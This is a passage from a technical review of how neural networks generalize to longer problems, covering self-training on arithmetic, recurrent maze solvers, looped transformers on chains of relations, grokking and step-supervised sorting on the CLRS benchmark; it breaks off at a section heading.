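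Errors with a pattern do more damage than random ones, and the formula can then predict better results than the model achieves. Injected errors that imitated the models' own, with dropped digits or digits off by one, hurt more than random answers. So did the models' real mistakes when the labels were equally accurate. Less accurate labels at one length produced an even less accurate model at the next, so $e$ grew from round to round. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. More data alone doesn't stop it, and generating five times as many multiplication solutions per round without filtering made the results worse.

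Wilson and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning with majority-vote labels. They argue that the error rate matters less than whether the errors push the model's weights in a common direction. In the five models they measured, the errors didn't do this, and the training updates closely matched those from correct labels. Training on correct labels still gave better final accuracy.

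Individual mistakes can persist even when training goes well overall. The model's accuracy on the 19-digit sums it had labelled wrongly fell further in later rounds, so repetition reinforced the wrong answers. The model could still go on to longer sums, and it tolerated injected errors better after 20 rounds than after five.

The starting model's accuracy also matters. Shin and colleagues had models find routes through grids of connected rooms, where an error in one room makes the whole route wrong. After twelve rounds of training on multi-room routes, a model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on routes of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% averaged 19.4%. If each model had solved every room independently at its starting accuracy, the averages would have been about 96% and 25%. The starting error rate on single rooms therefore accounts for much of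 the difference between the models, but not for all of the drop in accuracy on longer routes.

In the same study, models that labelled whole problems directly made little or no progress on addition, unlike Lee and colleagues' models. The steps may have been too large, because the study's models started from sums of three to seven digits and had to gain two digits per round.

These errors largely disappear if a reliable program can label the hard problems, but it is less clear that multiple rounds of training are still needed. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a language model proposed programming problems and an interpreter supplied the answers. Three rounds raised accuracy on a fresh exam from 8.3% to 16.7%. A single round on a matched amount of data reached 14.6%, an inconclusive difference of 2.1 points.

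### Why some tasks need repeated doubling

How far a model can go in one step depends partly on the structure of the task. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved results about this in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, for problems that start from a known state and apply a list of actions. The model writes down the state after each action, as in a scratchpad. To do this, attention has to find the current state and the next action. The feed-forward layer, which processes what attention has collected, then works out the new state.

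In the favourable case, exactly one action leads from any state to any other. Turning a six-position dial is an example, since only a turn of three places goes from position 2 to position 5. If the model looks up the wrong action, it usually gets the wrong state, so training strongly concentrates its attention on the right action. Huang and colleagues prove that a model trained on problems of one and two steps can solve problems of up to about $d^c$ steps, where $d$ is the size of the vocabulary and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

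Shuffling is less favourable because a model can attend to the wrong shuffle and still get the right answer. For example, if the state is the position of one card among five, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move that card from position 2 to position 5. Attention can therefore be less sharply focused when training ends.

That matters on longer problems because they contain more irrelevant actions, each of which takes a little attention. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of attention that misses the relevant places after training on short problems. For the dial-like case, Huang and colleagues derive a bound on the share that misses at length $L$. Without its constants, it is

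$$\epsilon_L \le \frac{L}{L + 1/\epsilon}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1%, the bound is about 5% at length 5 but 50% at length 100. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01%, the bound is only 1% at length 100.

For shuffles, a model trained at length $2^k$ is guaranteed to be able to solve problems of length $2^{k+1}$. Huang and colleagues describe this doubling as a limit, but their formal theorem doesn't show that longer problems must fail. The support for a limit comes from the attention argument and the experiments. Self-training can then extend the range further. The model labels problems of twice the length and trains on them, which focuses its attention enough for another doubling. Ten doublings take it from length 1 to length 1,024. Errors don't accumulate in the proof because nearly all of the model's labels at the doubled length are correct.

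The experiments fit this account. A one-layer transformer trained at length 5 was nearly perfect on dial problems up to length 160, but on shuffles it generalized only modestly beyond length 5. After self-training at lengths 10, 20 and 40, it did as well on shuffles as on dial problems, up to length 160.

### Whether the known method still constrains the model

By round 60 of ordinary addition, at most about a fifth of the training examples had answers known to be correct, and all of those were sums of ten digits or fewer. For longer sums, only the length filter limited what the model could learn from its own answers. The labels were answers without working, so nobody had specified a method for addition.

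Both filters would miss a longer version of the one-column rule, in which a model works out each carry from only the nearest five columns. It would get no more than about 15 of the 2 million starting sums wrong, and about one in 2,000 random 100-digit sums. Its answers would nearly always have the right length, and if several models learned the same rule, they would agree with one another.

Lee and colleagues tested for this with 20-digit sums in which carries run through as many as 20 columns. Chains that long almost never occur in random sums. After ten rounds, the models for reversed addition were nearly perfect on these sums, and the models for ordinary addition got 80% right when the chains were longest. A strict five-column rule would fail every time, so these models had learned something closer to full carrying. But to design this test, the researchers had to know how carrying works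 and be able to calculate the answers. If people know the method only for the easy version of a task, they can't build such a test for the hard one.

In Huang and colleagues' proof, the known method constrains the model throughout. The feed-forward layer learns from correct one-step examples how to apply each action and is then frozen, so this part is guaranteed to persist and self-training changes only where the model attends. Lee and colleagues had no such safeguard, since every round of training could change all the weights of their small models.

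Huang and colleagues also measured attention on harder problems, of lengths 10 and 20, in models trained at length 5. In the shuffle model, attention to the correct action weakened towards the end of the longer problems, while in the dial model it stayed fairly even. This fits their explanation, but these models had not yet been through self-training, and the measurements don't test what the attention causes. Lee and colleagues scored only the outputs, as did Shin and colleagues, so their results don't show whether models in the last round still used the mechanism from the first.

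## Recurrent networks run for longer on mazes and chains of relations

Lee and colleagues extended their models' range by retraining them on longer problems. A recurrent (or looped) network may not need retraining, because it applies one block of layers repeatedly, with the same weights each time, and can run for more passes on a harder problem. The looped network in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* was also trained to match targets for its hidden states, but most recurrent networks learn only from final answers. Researchers hope the block will learn one repeatable step of a method, because it has to be useful on every pass.

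### From small mazes to larger ones

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, tried this on three tasks.

| Task | Training problems | Harder test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Running parity of a string of bits | 32 bits | 40 and 44 bits |
| Path through a maze | 9 × 9 | 13 × 13 |
| Best move in a chess puzzle | 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 | 100,000 puzzles rated above 1,385 |

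In the parity task (the paper calls it prefix sums), the networks output the same running parities that Anil and colleagues' models wrote in their scratchpads, but all at once. Each layer computes a position's new value from that position and its immediate neighbours, so one pass through the four-layer block moves information at most four places, and longer strings need more passes.

The recurrent networks got 25 to 35% of the 40-bit strings right when they ran for about as many passes as in training. Feed-forward networks of the same depth, which have separate weights in every layer, got 22 to 25%. Extra passes raised the recurrent networks' accuracy to over 90%. Feed-forward networks with up to 528 layers never got above 53%, although information could travel at least as far through them as through the recurrent networks, so distance alone doesn't explain the difference.

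Recurrent networks trained with 20 passes solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% when run for five more. Extra passes helped only modestly on chess puzzles. Each puzzle's difficulty rating is based on how often human players solve it, and Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that a high rating may not mean the puzzle takes more computation.

The networks produce an output after every pass, which gives some idea of how they work. On a 40-bit string, one network settled the bits in order from the start, as a simple program would. On a maze, a network marked two routes out of one end and then dropped the wrong one. It had the right path for two passes before a few pixels flipped.

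### Overthinking

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) found that networks often lose a correct solution when they run for too long, a problem they called overthinking. The earlier experiments had partly avoided it by using the output from whichever pass had the highest confidence.

Bansal and colleagues made two changes. One, which they call recall, gives the block a fresh copy of the problem on every pass:

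$$\phi_{k+1} = r([\phi_k, x])$$

where $\phi_k$ is the hidden state after $k$ passes, $x$ is the problem and $r$ is the repeated block. Small distortions in the hidden state can then no longer erase the problem.

The other change is a progressive loss. The training program runs the network for a random number of passes $n$ and treats the result as a new starting point. It then runs $k$ more passes, also chosen at random, and scores the answer. It adjusts the weights only for what happened in those last $k$ passes. The total $n + k$ never exceeds a maximum $m$, which was 30 in the main experiments. The full loss is

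$$L = (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{full}} + \alpha L_{\text{progressive}}$$

where $L_{\text{full}}$ scores the answer after all $m$ passes from a normal start. A network trained like this can't rely on counting its passes, because the passes that count towards the progressive loss may start from a blank state or from a half-finished solution. A computation that works only on the fifth pass, for example, would be little use. The network has to learn a step that improves the solution from wherever it is.

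| Network | 512-bit strings | 13 × 13 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 38.2% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 0% | 85.6% | 0% |
| Recurrent with progressive loss | 11.3% | 86.1% | 0% |
| Recurrent with recall | 96.2% | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Recurrent with both | 97.1% | 99.9% | 97.3% |

The networks were still trained on 32-bit strings and 9 × 9 mazes. Recall accounted for most of the improvement. On bit strings, the progressive loss mainly reduced the number of passes needed to reach peak accuracy, from 466 to 237. On the largest mazes, it improved accuracy and made it much more consistent between training runs. These averages exclude networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy on the training problems, including one in five of the maze networks with recall.

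The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. Networks that succeed on moderately larger mazes can still fail on even larger ones. When Bansal and colleagues trained networks with another loss, which gave more weight to the answers from later passes, the networks solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 ones.

On chess, the gain over the plain recurrent network was only about four points (82.7% against 78.8%), and accuracy on much harder puzzles appeared to reach a limit.

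Bansal and colleagues also let a network work on a 13 × 13 maze for 50 passes, then replaced its hidden state with one from a different maze. Networks with recall then solved the original maze at least 97% of the time, whereas those without recall never did. Networks with recall can therefore use the input to correct a wrong hidden state, which explains why they can run for thousands of passes. The test doesn't show how they make the correction.

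### Stability in newer recurrent networks

*DART*, released in September 2026, keeps recall but changes what the network learns from. It adds a little random noise to the correct answer, so the target is a small region around the solution instead of a single point. A second network, the critic, learns to score these noisy answers higher than the main network's outputs. The main network then learns to match the correct answer and to raise the critic's score for its outputs.

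Networks trained with DART on 9 × 9 mazes solved 99.9% of 31 × 31 mazes. Ordinary training averaged 73.9%, but apparently over just two runs, one nearly perfect and the other at about 48%. Label smoothing, a much simpler technique that makes the targets slightly less certain, reached 98.2%, so most of the gain on mazes doesn't require a critic.

The progressive loss gave only 75% on these mazes, well below what Bansal and colleagues reported for mazes nearly twice as wide. The two results are hard to reconcile. They suggest that performance on mazes much larger than the training mazes depends heavily on the details of training and the random starting weights.

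Overthinking also returned on chess, even with recall. With ordinary training, accuracy reached 80.8% after 30 passes and fell to 0.9% by pass 50. DART raised the peak to 84.8%, but accuracy still fell to 11.1%. Adding the progressive loss kept accuracy at about 83.5% after 50 passes, with or without DART.

The Sudoku experiments used a different recurrent design, the Tiny Recursive Model, trained on puzzles with 20% of the grid blank. When half of the grid was blank, DART raised accuracy from 32.4% to 38.0% at one setting. Increasing the depth of computation from 42 to 84 layers added only about one percentage point. More passes can't make up for a method the network lacks, and *DART* notes that these networks have no explicit way to check a guess and backtrack.

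### The method behind the maze solutions

Those scores don't show how a network solves a maze. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examines one of the networks that Bansal and colleagues trained. With 3,000 passes, the network solved all 100 test mazes of size 99 × 99, so by the usual measure its method had carried over perfectly.

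They then changed the mazes in ways other than size. The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one route from start to finish. A simple method for such mazes is dead-end filling, which blocks off a dead end, which may create a new one behind it, and repeats until only the route remains. This method fails in a maze with loops because a loop has no dead end to fill.

The network failed in much the same way. On mazes with loops its accuracy dropped rapidly, and its answers often left whole loops in the path. Running it beyond 30 passes made no difference. Across 143,000 test mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time.

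Failing in the same way is much better evidence of a shared method than succeeding in the same way, because every correct method finds the same path through a maze without loops. But the network doesn't match dead-end filling perfectly. The start of every training maze had only one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more, the network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would solve them all and few people would call them harder. The failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew, so a test that varied only the size would not have revealed the problem.

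Including even a tiny fraction of mazes with loops in training greatly improved the networks' performance on such mazes but did not help them extrapolate to larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues could not identify the new method the networks had learned.

They also checked Bansal and colleagues' suggestion that the hidden state settles at a fixed point. Sometimes it instead alternated between two points or two loops of points, even on mazes the network solved correctly. The network's answer can stay the same while its hidden state changes, because many hidden states can produce the same output.

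### Following a chain of relations

Chains of relations are easier to follow step by step than mazes. Suppose Ann's teacher is Ben, Ben's neighbour is Cat and Cat's boss is Dan. The answer to "Ann, teacher, neighbour, boss" is Dan, and the intermediate entities are Ben and Cat. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped transformers on questions like this about an artificial network of facts. Each input had one starting entity and up to 11 relations, for a maximum of 12 tokens. They scored only the final entity during training.

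They compared two existing designs. MR-Loop adds the input back in on every pass and runs for as many passes as there are input tokens. DR-Loop receives the input only at the start, and in training it ran for a random number of passes between two and eight, whatever the length of the chain. In symbols,

$$\text{MR-Loop: } h_{t+1} = B(h_t + e) \qquad \text{DR-Loop: } h_{t+1} = B(h_t)$$

where $B$ is the repeated block, $h_t$ is the hidden state after $t$ passes and $e$ is the input. The designs differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show which difference leads to which mechanism.

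MR-Loop keeps the current entity at the marker that ends the question, where the answer will appear. In the example, the state there would stand for Ben, then Cat, then Dan. On each pass, attention from the marker moves to the next relation, and the model applies that relation to the entity. To read the entity, Liang and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the intermediate state, a technique called the logit lens. On 15-token inputs, the logit lens gave the correct entity at every step, including the steps beyond the training length.

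They then copied this state from one question into another, a test called an interchange intervention. If the mechanism is as described, the model should apply the second question's next relation to the first question's entity. On 20-token inputs, it did so in 100% of cases at the fifth relation, 93.8% at the eleventh and 95.2% at the fourteenth, which was three relations beyond anything in training.

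The model must also select the right relation at each step. Liang and colleagues found that the state of each relation changes once the model has used it. At the fourteenth relation, they replaced the state of the relation that was due with the state it had two passes later, after the model had used it. The model skipped that relation, and accuracy on the step fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. They then added a single vector to the replaced state, the average difference between the states of unused and used relations at positions 5 to 11. This restored accuracy to 93.8%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. So the same signal controls the choice of relation inside and outside the training range.

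DR-Loop learned the same task from the same kind of feedback but solves it differently. Its intermediate entities appear along the sequence, with Ben at the position of "teacher", Cat at "neighbour" and Dan at "boss". Each position combines the preceding entity with its own relation.

Swaps also supported this mechanism, but less strongly beyond the training range. Each swap copied in the state from a question with the same relations but a different starting entity. Doing this at the fifth relation produced the predicted entity at the next position in 90.6% of cases, compared with 56.3% at the twelfth.

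DR-Loop also shows that a model may be unable to use information that can be read from its state. After a few more passes, the logit lens could still identify an early entity 96.9% of the time, but the model could hardly use it for the next step. The score for the correct next entity fell from 0.650 with a fresh state to 0.038 with the older one. Adding a vector for the difference between fresh and old states raised it to 0.698.

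### Why longer chains fail

Both models eventually fail on longer chains, and the interventions show some of the reasons. On 30-token inputs, MR-Loop averaged only 5.5% accuracy on the steps between the twelfth and nineteenth relations. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state at its end marker with the state from the same chain cut to 20 tokens, at the same pass, accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%. The model could still select and apply most of the relations, but the extra length had damaged its representation of the entity it was applying them to. The signal separating used from unused relations also weakened, from about 28 at the fifteenth relation to 9.1 at the twenty-third.

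In DR-Loop, the intermediate entities gradually become less certain. On chains of 29 relations, the average peak probability of the correct entity fell from 0.982 at the fifth relation to 0.713 at the sixteenth.

Errors tend to persist in both models. If later steps are also more likely to go wrong than earlier ones, accuracy falls faster than it would with a constant error rate.

The maze networks, by contrast, could recover from a completely wrong hidden state. Receiving the input again on every pass can't be enough for this, because MR-Loop receives it too. MR-Loop overwrites each entity with the next one and marks the relations it has used, so to repair an error it would have to recover the earlier entity and make the right relation available again. Its training also always began from a blank state, so it was never trained to finish a damaged chain. A progressive loss might train it to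 do so, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

### Correct answers without the intended steps

A looped transformer can also succeed on longer problems without following every step. Another of Liang and colleagues' tasks starts with a number and, at each step, multiplies it by the next number in the input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus $M$:

$$s_k = (s_{k-1} x_k + 1) \bmod M$$

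Suppose $M = 50$ and two successive multipliers are 10 and 5. A starting value $s$ becomes $10s + 1$ and then $50s + 6$, which always leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 50. The steps before those two therefore don't affect the answer. A model that worked only from the latest such point would still get the right answer, however long the chain was.

A prime modulus rules out this shortcut, because multiplying two different values by the same number makes them equal only if that number is a multiple of the modulus. Both models did better with non-prime moduli. MR-Loop extended to longer chains for all five non-prime moduli, but for only one of the three primes, 11. DR-Loop succeeded on several of the non-prime moduli and failed on the primes.

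With $M = 50$, MR-Loop answered correctly on longer chains even though the logit lens recovered the early intermediate values only weakly. With $M = 11$, the logit lens recovered a much more complete sequence. This fits the idea that the model skips steps when it can, though the logit lens, like a probe, can miss values that are there. In the main experiments on relations, each relation never maps two entities to the same one, so no early step becomes irrelevant in this way.

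### Two-step questions in standard transformers

A looped model can store a fact once and look it up at any step. A standard transformer has different weights in each layer, so a fact stored in the early layers may not be available in the later ones. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found that this is a problem even for two-step questions. In one of their examples, the model has to combine "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964" to give the year Barack's wife was born.

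They trained an eight-layer transformer on an artificial set of 40,000 facts. The training data included every fact individually, but its two-step questions used only 95% of them. After about 14,000 updates, the model had learned the training questions but could answer fewer than 10% of new questions about the same facts. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them. This long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing is called grokking. On questions that combined the remaining 5% of facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million updates.

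Wang and colleagues found the circuit by replacing hidden states with ones from slightly altered questions and checking whether the answer changed. After grokking, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce the intermediate entity (Michelle, in the example), and the upper layers look up the second fact. The model therefore needs a second copy of the facts in its upper layers. Training only pushes the model to store a fact there if some question uses that fact in the second step, and the held-out facts never appeared in a two-step question.

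They explain the delay by how much the model has to store. In one setting, training included nine two-step answers for every individual fact. Memorizing everything would mean storing about ten items per fact, while the two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each fact. The model memorizes first, but weight decay, which penalizes large weights, gradually favours the two-step circuit because it stores less. In line with this, a higher proportion of two-step questions made the model generalize sooner, while a larger dataset with the same proportion did not.

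The model did generalize to held-out facts on comparison questions, such as which of two people is older, and Wang and colleagues found that it used a different circuit for them. It can look up each age without the other, so both lookups can happen in the lower layers, where every fact is stored, leaving only the comparison for the upper layers. Whether a method carries over can therefore depend on where in the network the model needs a fact, as well as on whether it has learned the rule.

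Sharing weights between layers should remove the need for a second copy. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with weight-sharing transformers in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*. The models learned to combine the held-out facts, but only after about a million updates. They began to produce the correct intermediate entity well before they could use it to answer the question.

But the circuit was much less useful for facts that were new to the model. He and colleagues taught a fully trained model 2,000 new facts individually, along with a sample of the old facts and questions about them. The model could immediately use a new fact in the first step of a question. When the new fact was needed in the second step, the model found the right intermediate entity but failed to look up the answer.

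This is surprising because both steps use the same weights. The model may have learned to retrieve the new facts from an entity named in the input, but not from the internal state it produces for an intermediate entity. He and colleagues did not test this explanation. The model needed either another long period of training or many more questions about the new facts.

They also trained models with added questions that used each held-out fact only in the second step. These models seemed to grok without forming the circuit. Their accuracy curve looked like ordinary grokking, but the logit lens did not show the intermediate entity in the middle layers. The models matched the others on the original held-out facts, but after learning new facts, they could not combine them with old ones at all.

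### Attention can bypass recurrence

Recurrence may also fail to help if another part of the network provides a shortcut. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested models that combine attention with an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network that updates its state once per token. The models read a list of key-value pairs, then had to give the last digit of the sum of the values and recall the value for one key. An LSTM is well suited to keeping the running sum, but attention is better at recall.

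On the sum alone, an LSTM trained at lengths of up to 25 was perfect at every tested length up to 100. All five ways of adding attention layers removed this ability. The combined models were at least 99% accurate at length 25, but scored between 11% and 73% at length 30 and fell to about 10%, the level of chance, by length 50.

Phan and colleagues then trained the recurrent part first, with attention switched off, and turned attention on later. Models trained this way were over 90% accurate on the combined task at three times the training length. The models became less accurate at length 100, which the researchers attributed to attention spreading over too many tokens. Huang and colleagues analysed the same weakness in shuffling problems.

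The order of training matters because the attention layers and the recurrent part can both fit short sequences. If the attention layers first learn a way to produce the sum that works only at those lengths, training does little to push the recurrent part toward the proper method. Phan and colleagues inferred this shortcut from the pattern of accuracy and did not identify the computation inside the attention layers.

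Several of these groups examined networks' internals on problems beyond the training range. Bansal and colleagues swapped hidden states on mazes slightly larger than those in training, and Knutson and colleagues tracked how the hidden state moved on much larger ones, but neither group identified the individual steps of a method. He and colleagues decoded the intermediate entities for new facts but did not intervene on them. Liang and colleagues went furthest, showing by intervention that the mechanisms used on short chains were still used on chains a few relations longer than those in training. The evidence in *DART* and in Phan and colleagues' study comes only from outputs.

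## Supervising each step of insertion sort

Most of the recurrent networks that solved mazes learned only from final answers, so researchers had to work out afterwards which method the networks were using. In neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers choose the method beforehand. The network applies one block repeatedly, and the training program compares the network's state after each pass with the state of a textbook algorithm at the same step.

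*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced the field's standard test, built from 30 textbook algorithms for tasks such as sorting, searching and finding paths. (CLRS stands for the textbook's four authors.) Networks usually train on problems with up to 16 items and are then tested on ones with 64.

### Encode, process, decode

Every CLRS problem takes the form of a graph, a set of nodes with links between them. For sorting, each number is a node, and in the usual setup every node can send a message to every other node. An encoder turns each number, its position and the current state of the algorithm into vectors. A processor, usually a graph neural network, then carries out one step. Leaving out some details, node $i$ updates its vector $h_i$ to

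$$h_i' = f_r\left(h_i, \max_j f_m(h_i, h_j)\right)$$

where $f_m$ computes the message from node $j$, the maximum keeps the largest value in each coordinate, and $f_r$ combines the result with what the node already held. A decoder reads the algorithm's next state from the new vectors. After the last step, another decoder reads the answer. The processor is recurrent, so it can run for more steps on a longer list.

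The records of the algorithm's state at each step are called hints. They are the targets of a pathway objective, whose loss is the output loss plus the sum of the hint losses over all steps. In a widely used version of the model, *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) averages the hint losses instead, so their weight doesn't grow with the number of steps.

Veličković and colleagues argue that hints matter because a limited set of inputs and outputs may not identify the algorithm. Sorting is an especially clear case because insertion sort and heapsort always give the same output, so only the hints distinguish them. They also warn that networks trained on hints usually deviate from the algorithm in subtle ways.

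### Sorting five numbers

Insertion sort takes the numbers in order and moves each one left until the number before it is no larger. These are the steps for (2, 4, 6, 3, 7):

| Step | $j$ | List before the step | Numbers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 4 6 3 7 | 2 and 4 | No swap, round ends |
| 2 | 3 | 2 4 6 3 7 | 4 and 6 | No swap, round ends |
| 3 | 4 | 2 4 6 3 7 | 6 and 3 | Swap |
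| 4 | 4 | 2 4 3 6 7 | 4 and 3 | Swap |
| 5 | 4 | 2 3 4 6 7 | 2 and 3 | No swap, round ends |
| 6 | 5 | 2 3 4 6 7 | 6 and 7 | No swap, round ends |

The index $j$ marks where each round starts and stays there until the round ends. Another index, $k$, follows the number as it moves left, and $i$ is the position just before $k$.

The CLRS hints are coarser than this. A node that receives messages from all the others can find its place in one step, so Veličković and colleagues recorded only one step per inserted number, or 15 steps for a list of 16. The main hint is a set of pointers from each number to the one before it in the current order. When the 3 moves between 2 and 4, three pointers change: 3 now points to 2, 4 points to 3, and 7 points to 6.

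### Answers that appear too early

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (September 2026), Konstantinos Mylonas and Thrasyvoulos Spyropoulos tested whether a network trained on these hints follows them. They trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort and recorded the output loss and hint loss separately. Over 1,000 training steps, the output loss fell quickly while the hint loss barely fell. The network's accuracy on a representative hint was low throughout the 15 steps.

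They then applied the decoder, normally used only at the end to read the answer, to the network's internal vectors after each step. Out of 64 lists of 16 numbers, the decoded list was fully sorted in 5 cases after step 2, 13 after step 3, 32 after step 4 and 52 by step 10. Insertion sort itself finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call the network's early sorting "rush-to-output".

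A network with links between all the nodes can sort more easily than by insertion sort. Each node could find its predecessor in the sorted order in a single pass by taking the largest of the numbers below its own. For 6, the numbers below are 2, 4 and 3, so the predecessor is 4. This method is correct for lists of any length, but a network that only approximates the comparisons may have trouble when the numbers are close together. The benchmark draws its numbers from between 0 and 1, so 64 of them are about four times as tightly packed as 16. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did not identify the method their network used, and an early answer doesn't prove that it was this one.

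The result has other limits. Training ran for 1,000 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original benchmark, and the hint loss might have fallen with more training. The test lists were also no longer than the training lists.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, had already made a related measurement on lists of 64 numbers, with networks trained for up to 10,000 steps. After each pass, they counted how many pointers matched the network's final output. In a network trained without hints, nearly all of them matched after the first few passes. In a network trained with hints, the pointers settled partly in sequence, so the hints had some effect on how it worked. But the order the network predicted as a hint was poorly related to its final answer. They suggest that the network may treat the hints as a separate task.

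The loss allows this because it adds the two errors together and doesn't require the network to compute its answer from the hints. The network also receives the original problem again on every pass, which Bansal and colleagues called recall. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) think recall is probably why hints had helped networks more with following the algorithm's steps than with getting the final answer right.

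### When hints make the answers worse

Many networks trained with hints did worse than those trained without them, though a network that simply ignored its hints should do about as well. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, compared training with and without hints for three kinds of processor on all 30 algorithms. The average score on larger problems was lower with hints for all three. The standard message-passing network scored 51.0% with hints and 60.0% without, and training without hints gave better results on 22 of the 30 algorithms. For a processor based on attention, it gave better results on 16 of the 30. Mahdavi and colleagues dropped hints from the rest of their experiments.

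Some of the harm may have come from the training procedure. The original benchmark used teacher forcing about half of the time, giving the network the correct hints during training. Ibarz and colleagues found that this made sorting significantly worse, most likely because those hints are missing at test time. Removing teacher forcing, along with several other changes, raised the average score across the benchmark by more than 20 points.

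Bevilacqua and colleagues retrained the improved model with hints, and the version without hints still scored higher on 12 of 17 algorithms, though many of the differences were small. The four sorting algorithms are the most useful to compare because they all have the same correct output. The scores below are for lists of 64 numbers, and the last column is for Hint-ReLIC, Bevilacqua and colleagues' own way of using hints.

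| Source of the hints | No hints | Ordinary hints | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 77.3% | 75.3% | 92.7% |
| Bubble sort | 81.3% | 79.9% | 92.9% |
| Quicksort | 71.6% | 70.5% | 93.3% |
| Heapsort | 68.5% | 32.1% | 95.2% |

(The scores without hints differ because the networks still ran for as many passes as each algorithm takes.)

Ordinary hints made no clear difference for three of the algorithms, but heapsort's hints cut the score by more than half. Heapsort's hints describe a more complicated state than the other algorithms' hints do, including a tree-like arrangement of the numbers, and learning to predict that state may have interfered with learning to sort. But Hint-ReLIC got its best sorting result with heapsort, so the harm must have come largely from how the training used the hints.

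Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did even better on sorting, reaching 98.7% without any hints. They let the network feed intermediate predictions back to itself, as a hint-trained network does, but did not score those predictions. They also removed the numbers' positions from the input, since the sorted order doesn't depend on them. These two changes alone gave 90.7%, with large differences between training runs.

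The rest of the gain came from an extra term in the loss. Any sorting method that only compares numbers takes the same steps on (2, 4, 6, 3, 7) as on (10, 50, 80, 20, 90), because their numbers are in the same relative order. The extra term rewards the network for having similar internal vectors at every step on two such lists. It therefore teaches the network a property that many sorting methods share, rather than the steps of a particular one.

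These scores are the percentage of correct pointers, so they can be much higher than the percentage of lists sorted correctly. If errors were independent, a network with 98.7% of its pointers right would sort only about 44% of lists of 64 numbers correctly. Errors probably cluster, which would make the share of correctly sorted lists higher.

Success without hints also doesn't extend to every task. Hint-ReLIC scored higher than Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's networks on 10 of the 17 algorithms that both groups tested. On Floyd-Warshall, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points, Hint-ReLIC scored 72.2% and their networks scored 42.2%. Sorting may be unusually easy without hints because the network can use such a short parallel method.

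### Hint-ReLIC

Hint-ReLIC uses hints to teach the network what it can ignore. Bubble sort starts by comparing the first two numbers in a list. It therefore begins by swapping 2 and 1 on both (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 5, 3), and the added 5 makes no difference to this step. The 5 does matter in (2, 5, 1, 3), because the first comparison is between 2 and 5.

Bevilacqua and colleagues divide the state of a problem at each step into a part that determines the next step and a part that doesn't. During training, they add items to the part that doesn't matter. For insertion sort, for instance, one can put a 5 at the end of (2, 4, 6, 3, 7) without changing how the 3 is inserted. The network should then represent that step in the same way for both lists. With one altered copy $x'$ of each problem $x$, the loss at step $t$ is essentially

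$$L_t = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp \phi(f(x,i), f(x',i))}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp \phi(f(x,i), f(x',j))} + \alpha\,\text{KL}$$

where $f(x, i)$ is the network's representation of a possible hint $i$, such as "3 comes after 2", and $\phi$ measures how similar two representations are. The fraction is large when the representation of a hint matches its counterpart in the altered problem and differs from the alternatives, such as "3 comes after 6". The KL term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes differences between the network's predictions on altered versions of the problem. This objective replaces the ordinary loss for predicting the next hint.

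Bevilacqua and colleagues prove that if irrelevant items don't affect the representation when the network has to tell every hint apart, they also don't affect it when the network predicts the next step. The theorem assumes that training has met the first condition, but the loss only encourages this. The altered problems had at most one more item than the largest training problem, so the network still had to extend what it learned to 64 items.

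Part of Hint-ReLIC's gain came from hints that Bevilacqua and colleagues added to reverse the pointers, so that each number has a record of what points to it. On insertion sort, the reversed pointers raised the ordinary model's score from 75.3% to 87.2%, and the new objective raised it to 92.7%. The objective mattered far more on heapsort, where the model scored 49.1% with the reversed pointers alone and 95.2% with the full method.

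Hint-ReLIC requires more than a record of the algorithm's steps. To add items that don't change a step, people also have to know what that step depends on, at least to a good approximation.

### Replacing vectors with a fixed set of states

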